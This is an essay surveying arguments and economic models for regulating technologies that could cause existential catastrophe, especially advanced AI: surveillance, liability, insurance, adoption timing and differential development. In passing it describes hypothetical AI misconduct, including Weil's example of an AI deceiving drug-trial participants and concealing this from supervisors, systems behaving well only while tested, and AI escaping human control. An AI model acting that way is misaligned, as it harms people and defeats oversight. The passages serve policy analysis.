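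- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up. Bostrom imagines a planet on which greenhouse gases raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.
- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends to release. In his example, a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the whole planet into "strange matter", although physicists consider the chance of this negligible.

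### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much if mass destruction became easy. Even if half the people who wanted to destroy civilisation changed their minds, he thinks the risk might fall by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the remaining half would often be more than enough to destroy it. He supports slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but this gives no lasting protection if defence is always harder than attack.

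A general solution would therefore need both preventive policing and strong global governance. The policing would have to be good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and sends suspicious ones to human officers, who can dispatch police or a drone. The global governance would have to prevent wars between major powers and make every country police its own population, since a single country that refused could become a refuge for someone building a deadly virus.

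These systems would take years to build, but people might learn of a new danger only hours or days before someone used it. For some dangers, the system would have to be in place before anyone knew the danger existed. A government could build the system and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future ruler could turn on.

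He does not recommend any of this outright. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The possibility that it is true is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that reason grows stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. Other considerations could outweigh that reason, and he leaves most of them out of the paper.

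### Whether AI could do so much damage

In *The Myth of AGI*, Milton Mueller rejects the first premise for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. He thinks fears of AGI rest on three connected fallacies: that a machine's intelligence can be fully general, that machines will have human-like goals and a wish to survive, and that superior intelligence would give them almost unlimited power over physical resources and institutions. A later version of the paper, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*.

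The point about power is serious, because an AI system needs electricity and computers and can't build a factory just by thinking about one. But it wouldn't need unlimited power to do enormous damage. It might break into computer networks or deceive people into helping it, and companies and armies might put it in charge of important systems. Such break-ins are easier to imagine than they were in 2023 because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which helped change Amodei's mind about regulation.

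A machine could also be dangerous without a human-like wish to survive. In an example Bostrom gave in 2002, people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant computer to do so. The machine isn't hostile to them and only pursues the goal they gave it. But the example assumes that the machine already has enormous power, so it answers Mueller's doubts about motives but not his doubts about power. Neither doubt applies much to misuse, because a person who uses AI to design a weapon supplies the motive and can do the physical work.

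Steve Fuller, who co-wrote *The Proactionary Imperative*, doubts that any technology poses an existential risk. Writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he argued that humans are not powerful enough to build a weapon that would kill everyone, and that they are able to recover from their mistakes. Humanity's survival so far fits his view, but survivors would see the same record whether the danger had been slight or they had been very lucky.

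Cremer and Kemp instead criticize people who study existential risk for relying on probabilities they can't justify. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, with AI as the largest contributor. They argue that researchers often prioritize speculative dangers over well-documented ones because nobody can rule the speculative ones out. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability can seem to justify any sacrifice. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a stranger who claims to be a wizard and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet.

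People who worry about AI usually reply that its risk is far larger than the chance that the stranger is a wizard. This is fair if they can defend the estimate. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a danger should have to pass a plausibility test before it receives much attention. It would be sensible to require the same test before imposing expensive controls.

### Whether smaller mistakes would come first

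If a catastrophe is permanent, nobody can learn from it, so the second premise is true by definition. The disagreement is about whether smaller accidents would come first and teach people enough to prevent it.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord is fairly hopeful about this. He thinks that if progress is gradual, people will be able to see the danger in existing systems instead of having to extrapolate, and the United States and China might then agree not to build superintelligence. But if AI systems begin to improve AI rapidly (recursive self-improvement), the leading company could gain the equivalent of many years on its rivals. There would then be less time to learn from early failures and more pressure to race.

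Experts can also be wrong about how large a mistake will be. Nielsen (2026) begins *Which Future?*, a talk on superintelligence, with Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. Bostrom explains that they had assumed only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but the other contributed even more. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

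In 1942, scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it would not. Had they made an error like the one at Castle Bravo, the first atomic test would have killed everyone, and no one would have been left to learn from the mistake, as weapons designers did after Castle Bravo.

Even a clear warning may not lead to action. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. A series of small AI accidents would give governments better evidence, but governments would still have to agree on how to respond.

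### Whether control in advance would work

Cremer and Kemp accuse many researchers of assuming that people will inevitably build any powerful technology. As a counterexample, they point to weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned hostile uses of such techniques, and research seems to have declined afterwards. Cremer and Kemp ask why people who consider AI the greatest danger so often recommend research on building it safely, when they could also recommend a moratorium. They therefore criticize the existential risk literature partly for being too reluctant to control technology.

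The treaty against weather warfare shows that countries can give up a military technology, but making rain over an enemy's roads was never worth as much to them as advanced AI might be. Laser separation of uranium is a harder case, because it could make fuel for power stations cheaper but could also make it easier to produce material for bombs. If an international body banned it, energy companies would probably comply and North Korea might not, in which case the ban would mostly stop the peaceful uses. An AI treaty without good inspections could have the same problem.

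Some defenders of political liberty and rapid progress argue that control could increase the danger by delaying antidotes, such as better vaccines against engineered viruses. If every dangerous technology has an antidote that research can find, people are in danger only while they have the technology without the antidote. Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in year 10 and its antidote in year 20. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive in years 5 and 10, and the dangerous period would last five years instead of ten.

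The arithmetic is right, but an antidote may not exist. Bostrom suggests that nothing may ever protect cities from nuclear weapons. Even after an antidote is invented, someone has to manufacture and distribute it, and doubling the speed of research doesn't necessarily double the speed of passing laws or reaching international agreements. If a single use of the dangerous technology would be fatal, five years of exposure may be no better than ten. The argument works best for dangers that do their damage slowly and that scientists already have a good idea how to defend against.

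### The danger of permanent tyranny

The most important drawback of control in Bostrom's general solution is that it might create a tyranny nobody could overthrow. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government guided by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. A permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe under his definition, so the fourth premise requires comparing two existential risks.

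Suppose a policy lowers the chance of a technological catastrophe from 3 to 1 per cent but creates a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad and don't overlap, the total risk falls from 3 to 2 per cent, and the policy is worthwhile on this count. If the policy instead creates a 4 per cent chance of tyranny, it makes things worse.

Defenders of liberty have reasons to expect the second result. Governments have killed enormous numbers of their own citizens, and a world government with total surveillance would have to suppress many people who hated it. It might hold back harmless inventions because a changing society is harder to control. It would also want powerful AI and weapons for itself, so it would keep developing the technologies it was supposed to restrain.

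They also point out that a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Many countries could tax carbon emissions but subsidise fossil fuels instead. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the problem of a safe first strike "trivial", because the authority could forbid an attack. This leaves open whether its rulers would want to forbid one.

Cremer and Kemp add evidence from past emergencies. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions later supported a much larger surveillance system. During the Cold War, the threat of a sudden attack helped to justify giving the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had greater emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the size and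 severity of the disaster. Officials who believed that humanity's survival was at stake could justify almost any measure.

Bostrom has two replies. The first is that engineers might design a surveillance system that works only with the permission of several independent bodies and shows each body only the information it needs, though he concedes that this may not work in practice. The second, which is a guess about politics, is that a government that builds a careful system in calm times might avoid building a much worse one in a panic.

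The tyranny objection is very strong against permanent surveillance of everyone, but much weaker against requiring a few AI companies to test their models or certain laboratories to check their staff's backgrounds. Bostrom suggests starting with such limited measures, although he warns that they would protect against only some dangers. Supporters of AI regulation can accept most of what the critics say about world government and still favor these rules.

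### Misuse, accident and loss of control

How much control a danger requires depends on how the harm would occur. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to do damage, while accidents happen when people misjudge what a technology will do. Loss of control, which is particular to advanced AI, occurs when a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it.

| Risk | Control in advance that could help | Main weakness |
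|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Restricting who can use dangerous capabilities, and protecting the model's files from theft | Fails once many people can copy or build the technology |
| **Accident** | Testing, safety standards and gradual introduction | Tests can miss a danger that nobody has thought of |
| **Loss of control** | Testing and strict limits before internal use, with a reliable way to shut the system down | A capable system might behave well only while people are testing it |

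A test just before public release could reveal that a model helps people make weapons, but it may come too late to prevent loss of control, which could begin when the company uses the model to write the company's software or train the next model. Identity checks on customers would help prevent misuse but not loss of control.

The categories can also overlap. Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the example of nuclear weapons. Governments build them deliberately, but keeping large numbers ready to launch creates a risk of accidental war. Competition can create the same overlap in AI, because a company that believes its model is unsafe may release it anyway for fear that a less careful rival will take the lead.

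In Bostrom's version of the Manhattan Project, the scientists calculate a 1 per cent chance that the bomb will ignite the atmosphere, and they need ten more years of research to be sure. Their leaders would want to wait, but they might go ahead for fear that Hitler was building a bomb and would accept the risk. They would need a way to make sure that Germany waited too. A better safety test would not solve this problem, because the leaders would already know about the danger.

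## The economics of waiting, liability and prior approval

A company might release a technology it believes to be unsafe because it fears a rival, or because it might never have to pay for the damage. Liability makes a firm careful only if the firm expects to be sued and has enough to lose. Economists have worked out when liability is sufficient and when governments also need to set rules in advance. More recently, they have modeled how long society should wait before using a technology that may turn out to be dangerous.

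### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares the two approaches on four grounds and is still the standard treatment.

1. Who knows more about the risk. A firm usually knows its own operations better than an official does, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm.
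2. Whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do.
3. Whether anyone would sue. Victims of pollution, for instance, may never find out who made them ill.
4. Administrative cost. Courts have to act only when something goes wrong, while inspectors have to check everyone.

Shavell concluded that existing law was broadly sensible to rely on liability for ordinary accidents and to add regulation for serious dangers to health or the environment, because the harm from those dangers can exceed a firm's assets or be hard to trace.

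He put the argument into equations in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Suppose that a firm spends *x* on precautions, that the probability of an accident is then *p*(*x*), and that an accident would do harm *h*. Society wants the firm to minimise the total cost,

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

But a firm with assets *y*, which victims would sue with probability *q*, will instead minimise

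*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

A firm can't lose more than it owns. Take a firm with $1 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm's expected liability is only $10 million, even if its victims are certain to sue. A precaution that cost $50 million and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the firm's expected liability by only $5 million, so the firm would not buy it.

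Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard based on the average. Safe firms then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little. It is often best to combine a fairly low standard with liability, which gives the more dangerous firms a reason to do more than the standard requires. If firms have very few assets or little chance of facing a lawsuit, liability adds nothing, and only the standard leads them to take precautions.

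Regulation looks better in this model when firms are similar. This matters for frontier AI because an agency could study a handful of developers individually, provided the developers themselves understood the danger.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, add a reason why firms themselves might want rules in advance. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of an unpredictable judgment can discourage useful activity. A safety standard can therefore encourage innovation if firms that meet it face lower damages or none. This would work badly for AI if the standard missed the main danger, because developers who met it would have little financial reason to look for that danger.

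### Making developers pay for a disaster that has not happened

Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it could not fully compensate its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests testing whether frontier AI companies are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay about $20 billion, a sum that insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. The answer varies by company. Google's parent, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, while a start-up with a dangerous model might have almost nothing. No company could pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions.

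Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to reform liability law rather than replace it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes that courts award punitive damages for "near misses", meaning accidents small enough for the company to pay for but similar to something much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Each person suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm.

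Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for developers to expect to pay for about as much harm as they expect to cause. The award in the example achieves this only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A court could correct for this by awarding $20 billion, but many companies couldn't pay that either.

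There are legal obstacles too. Punitive damages traditionally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are many times the actual harm. This one would be 200 times as large. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could change these rules. He adds that regulators have to estimate the risk of catastrophe too, and must do so before any system has failed.

The proposal depends on someone surviving a smaller accident and suing. If an AI system behaves well until it can do irreparable damage, there will be no smaller accident to sue over. Weil accepts this limit, although he sees no strong reason to expect such a case. In an online discussion, he also conceded that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk much. He would therefore award punitive damages only where the cheapest precautions against the small accident would also make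 a catastrophe less likely.

The other part of Weil's plan is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer that the model was safe enough, or show that it had the capital to insure itself. Weil admits that this is partly control in advance. He was still defending the plan in early 2026, together with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care (Harvard College, 2026).

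Insurance is only a partial remedy, because insurers can also pay only so much. If a policy pays at most $20 billion, a 0.2 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe adds only about $40 million to the premium, although the expected harm is $2 billion. Compulsory insurance can also shut out small firms that would do more good than harm.

Insurers would also need to put a price on events that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that underwriters independently estimate their probability and cost. American terrorism insurers already do something like this. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The proposed method would make the estimates less arbitrary, but nobody could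 check them against past disasters.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Liability encourages a firm to be careful when it acts, but society may also gain if the firm waits. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when people expect to learn more, an irreversible decision has a hidden drawback, because they lose the chance to use what they learn. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

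Suppose that a technology has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 500. Deploying it now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

If society waits until it knows the truth, it gives up 20 of the benefit but never deploys the harmful version. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72

So waiting is better, even though the technology is probably safe and deploying it now has a positive expected value.

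The result changes if people can undo the harm at a cost of 50. Deploying now is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, and there is no reason to wait. The result also changes if waiting teaches them nothing, because they then take the same gamble later, which is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 500 = 22.

Even an imperfect safety test can justify a delay. If the test never rejects a safe technology, the delay is worthwhile as long as the test catches the harmful version more than 36 per cent of the time. A moratorium without any testing is much harder to defend.

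The example also shows why firms may not wait when they should. If a firm collects the whole benefit but can lose at most 50, deploying now is worth 85 to the firm and 40 to society. Limited liability leads the firm to decide as if the harm could be cheaply undone.

### Learning from time and learning from use

Two economic models of AI adoption reach nearly opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn from the passage of time. A new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. If one does happen, some sectors will be unable to switch back to the old technology.

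Let *N* and *O* be what a sector produces with the new and the old technology. In the main version of the model, the sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* ÷ (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1) × *N* ÷ (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, *μ* is the probability that the technology is prone to a disaster, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the total loss if the sector is stuck, which is the old output it gives up plus the damage in excess of the new output. Damage is *δ* times the new output, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the two growth rates.

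Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability that the new technology is disaster-prone at 20 per cent, doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts (about 10 per cent) to include lesser misuses. They also assume that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, that half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to switch away from it, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows at 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

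Most adoption comes late. With the slower-growing technology, the equation implies that only about 3 per cent of sectors should have switched after 20 years, when the probability that the technology is disaster-prone has fallen to about 8 per cent, and about 78 per cent after 40 years.

Counterintuitively, the model implies that people should adopt a better technology more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when misused and this damage keeps growing, whereas a short delay gives up little of the whole future benefit. The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate of 4 per cent. At that rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount, and one that grows by 3.8 per cent has a present value of 500 times that amount. The model doesn't work if growth reaches 4 per cent, so it can't represent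 the rapid growth that many people expect from advanced AI. The result also reverses in sectors where damage would be smaller than the technology's output, so faster growth there is a reason to adopt sooner.

In this model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know how much damage each sector could do. A single tax on all sectors would delay adoption without changing which sectors adopt first, and that order may be wrong. Disinformation, for example, might ruin a democracy and still be profitable for social media companies. In that case it can help to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen, while leaving the others free to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a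 small supervised trial.

Their assumption that learning doesn't depend on use is the one that Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, rejects. He divides time into two periods. In the first, society uses AI at some rate *x* between 0 and 1. If AI is harmful, the chance that people find out is also *x*, so using it everywhere reveals the truth and not using it reveals nothing. If the original probability of harm is *μ* and no harm appears, the probability falls to

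*μ*(1 − *x*) ÷ [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*]

Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that the damage would be 5 if it is harmful, and that people value the second period at 90 per cent of the first. If they cannot learn from using AI, they should use it only if the chance of harm is below 20 per cent. If they can learn from using it and stop if it proves harmful, they should adopt it everywhere if the chance is below about 32 per cent. Between 20 and 32 per cent, what they learn is worth more than the loss they expect in the first period.

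If adoption is irreversible, learning moves people towards the middle. With the same numbers and a 15 per cent chance of harm, the best first step is to use AI at about 73 per cent of the full rate instead of everywhere. With a 21 per cent chance, it is about 47 per cent instead of nothing. Gans compares these cases with "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm without anyone adopting the technology:

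| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **People learn from use** | Learning speeds up adoption | Learning slows optimists and can speed up pessimists |
| **People learn in the lab** | Learning makes no difference to early adoption | Learning slows optimists and makes no difference to pessimists |

Each assumption suits different harms. A laboratory can show whether a model helps people find weaknesses in software, but it could not have shown how AI would affect schools, because students may lose motivation at first and later find better ways to learn. Gans has familiar harms in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation, and he assumes that damage rises in proportion to use, so a small trial does only a little harm. This would not be true of a system that escapes human control, since a single copy might be enough to cause serious harm.

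### Growth against extinction

Neither of these models is about human extinction, which Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, examines directly. He imagines that AI raises consumption by a rate *g* each year but carries a constant yearly risk *r* of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

*r* × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. An American year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates, and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so *v* is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less to gain from extra money.

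With growth of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, people should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 per cent |
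| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 per cent |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, people should stop at once in all three cases. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", so the pattern matters more than the numbers.

With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, but with a coefficient of 2, well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale it is 6 today and could never exceed 7, so no amount of wealth would justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

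If AI also lengthens lives by curing diseases, Jones finds that people may accept large existential risks even with a high coefficient of risk aversion, because they are risking lives to save lives. This explains much of the gap between the risks accepted in his cautious cases and the 97 per cent risk that Bostrom calculated people alive today could accept.

### How much safety a delay buys

In Jones's simple model the risk never changes, so a pause achieves nothing, but in Bostrom's models safety research can reduce it. In a simplified version of these, people have 40 years left to live on average, and so about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any given year. If a successful superintelligence would give them very long lives, they should wait as long as another year of research raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 per cent of its current value.

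Suppose the risk of disaster is now 50 per cent. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to 20 per cent, which takes about nine years. If research removes the risk five times as fast, waiting stops being worthwhile in less than five years. If it removes only a hundredth a year, people should launch the technology immediately, because they would die faster than it became safer. Bostrom likewise finds that the best delay is longest when safety research is fairly slow but not useless. Discounting the future by 3 per cent a year makes these delays longer, since distant centuries of life then count for less.

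Bostrom left for later work the question of which timing would minimise existential risk.

The productivity of safety research is also the central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not the Gans who modelled learning from use). Gan considers a regulator who makes two promises, both taken from proposals for pacing AI. The first is to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling of about 1 per cent. The second is to delay no advance in capability by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't take the lead.

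In Gan's scenario, a company would need 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Without better safety methods, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if the company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the total is about 17 months. The company has at most 30 months, so the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

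Gan's solution is to do the safety research first and then repeat the original development schedule. This works because computing power quadruples every year in the scenario. A company that starts a year late can follow that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity at which this plan meets both promises, it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

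The plan is much less attractive if methods that work on today's models fail on later ones. The 75 per cent starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers whether a regulator should take the computing power from customers or from the research that makes models more capable. Taking it from customers delays nothing. If they give up services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months, the risk falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if it starts lower. Slowing capability research as well would reduce the risk by less than one further percentage point for the same loss of services to customers.

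That conclusion depends on how companies use their computers. If computers used for research can't serve customers once the research is finished, customers lose less from delay, and slowing research becomes the way to gain safety with the smaller loss. The same is true if research takes up more than 64 per cent of a company's computing power. In one frontier company's accounts for 2026, at least 73 per cent of computing spending is for something other than serving paying customers. Both papers use the same scenario, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the numbers in the first.

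### The assumptions that drive the disagreement

| Model | What reduces the danger or the doubt | Main benefit of AI | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acemoglu and Lensman** | Years without a disaster | Somewhat faster growth | Adopt over 40 to 60 years |
| **Gans** | Using AI, or testing it | A fixed gain from each use | Adopt quickly if people can go back |
| **Jones** | Nothing | Very fast growth | From stopping at once to 40 years of use |
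| **Bostrom** | Safety research | Much longer lives | Usually wait less than ten years |
| **Gan** | Safety research | Better services | Safety research first, within a one-year delay |

Evidence could help resolve some of these differences. Researchers could record which harms developers find before release and which appear only in use. If testing finds most of the serious harms, the case for waiting is stronger, but if it finds few, a longer testing period would add little protection. Researchers could also check whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

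Other differences are about values. Experiments can't determine how much weight people should give to distant centuries or to people who may never be born. Economists can estimate risk aversion from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, but applying those estimates to human extinction is a large extrapolation.

Most of the models also leave out rivals. In the earlier example, waiting to learn the truth was worth 72 and deploying now was worth 40. If a rival will deploy the technology anyway and the harm would reach everyone, waiting is worth only 22, the same as if people learned nothing, because they could not avoid the danger they learned about. If the rival might hold back, waiting is still better than deploying now as long as the chance that the rival deploys is below 64 per cent.

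## Positions between precaution and permission

If a rival will release a dangerous technology anyway, a government that only waits gains little. It may gain more by using the time to build defences, or by preparing to act when the danger is clearer. Four schools of thought recommend some version of this, and all reject the idea that governments must choose between free release and prior approval.

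A recent case helps to compare these positions. In April 2026, reports credited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with finding "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical", a phrase that *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) repeats. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Attackers could use such a model to break into computers, but the makers could also use it to fix their software first. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access for this purpose through a programme called Project Glasswing. Suppose another company has just built a similar model and expects competitors to match it within months.

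### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed *differential technological development* in 2002. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be completely effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-depleting chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if it released machines that copy themselves in the wild. People have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive, so he recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

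Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology:

- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers is an example, and cryptographers are trying to get it into use before powerful quantum computers exist.
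- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, like the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

Solar power is also the best evidence that policy can change the order in which technologies develop. Governments and companies supported it for decades while it was too expensive to compete. Sandberg, in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, notes that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by 89 per cent.

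Protective technology also needs less agreement than a ban. Sandberg points out that the diversity that undermines a ban helps a defensive project. Suppose that 20 laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 per cent. The chance is the same that at least one of 20 independent funders will back a useful vaccine, if each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so.

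To get flaws repaired sooner, the company would give the flaw-finding model first to the people who maintain widely used software, pay for tools that write and test patches, and delay general access until the maintainers had fixed the worst flaws. Project Glasswing followed roughly this order.

The strongest objection is that people often can't tell in advance which technologies are defensive. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. The flaw-finding model is even harder to classify, because people can use the same list of flaws to repair software or to attack it. Even a patch can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong.

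Sandberg replies that prediction is unreliable but not hopeless. It is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to see its effects. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. But Sandberg says the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, so his reply is a better defence of speeding up vaccines than of sorting AI models into safe and dangerous ones. Deciding which users should get an AI model first is more practical.

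The principle can also support opposite policies on AI. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, while developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) instead considers slowing AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology together, so that a delay in one doesn't leave people exposed to the others, but warns that the necessary coordination may be hard. Sandbrink et al. offer the principle only as one consideration among several. The journal version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), concludes that predicting a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable".

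### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that delaying technology does great harm but argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. He called his alternative *d/acc*, in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, as long as those technologies don't give more power to a central authority.

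Buterin thinks these two aims support each other. Switzerland could leave most decisions to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people turn to a strong protector, who may never give up power. He objects to many plans for AI safety because they give a small group extreme and secret powers and depend on that group to use them well. In his update, *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months without anyone having to order a lockdown. This is possible because buildings filter their air, people carry devices that detect the virus, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine from published instructions.

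Buterin's answer to the flaw-finding model is software with fewer flaws. Bankless (2026) reported that he expects AI-assisted formal verification to become one of the most important tools in computer security. In formal verification, a programmer writes down exactly what a program should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that it does so. If the proof rules out a kind of flaw, no model can find one, however capable. Buterin would presumably want these tools to be free and open, whereas under Project Glasswing a company chose whose software to protect first. But a proof covers only what the programmer thought to specify, and very little software now in use has one.

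Buterin also suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI system takes over that equipment during a catastrophic attack. A power company would then have a strong reason to secure its network. A small hospital might have the same reason but no money to act on it, and little to pay victims afterwards.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. If superintelligence is only about six years away, they argued, nobody will have time to rebuild the world's software and ventilate its buildings, so governments must also slow the dangerous technology. He first proposes making the users of AI liable, along with the companies that develop it or sell access to it. If that proved too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

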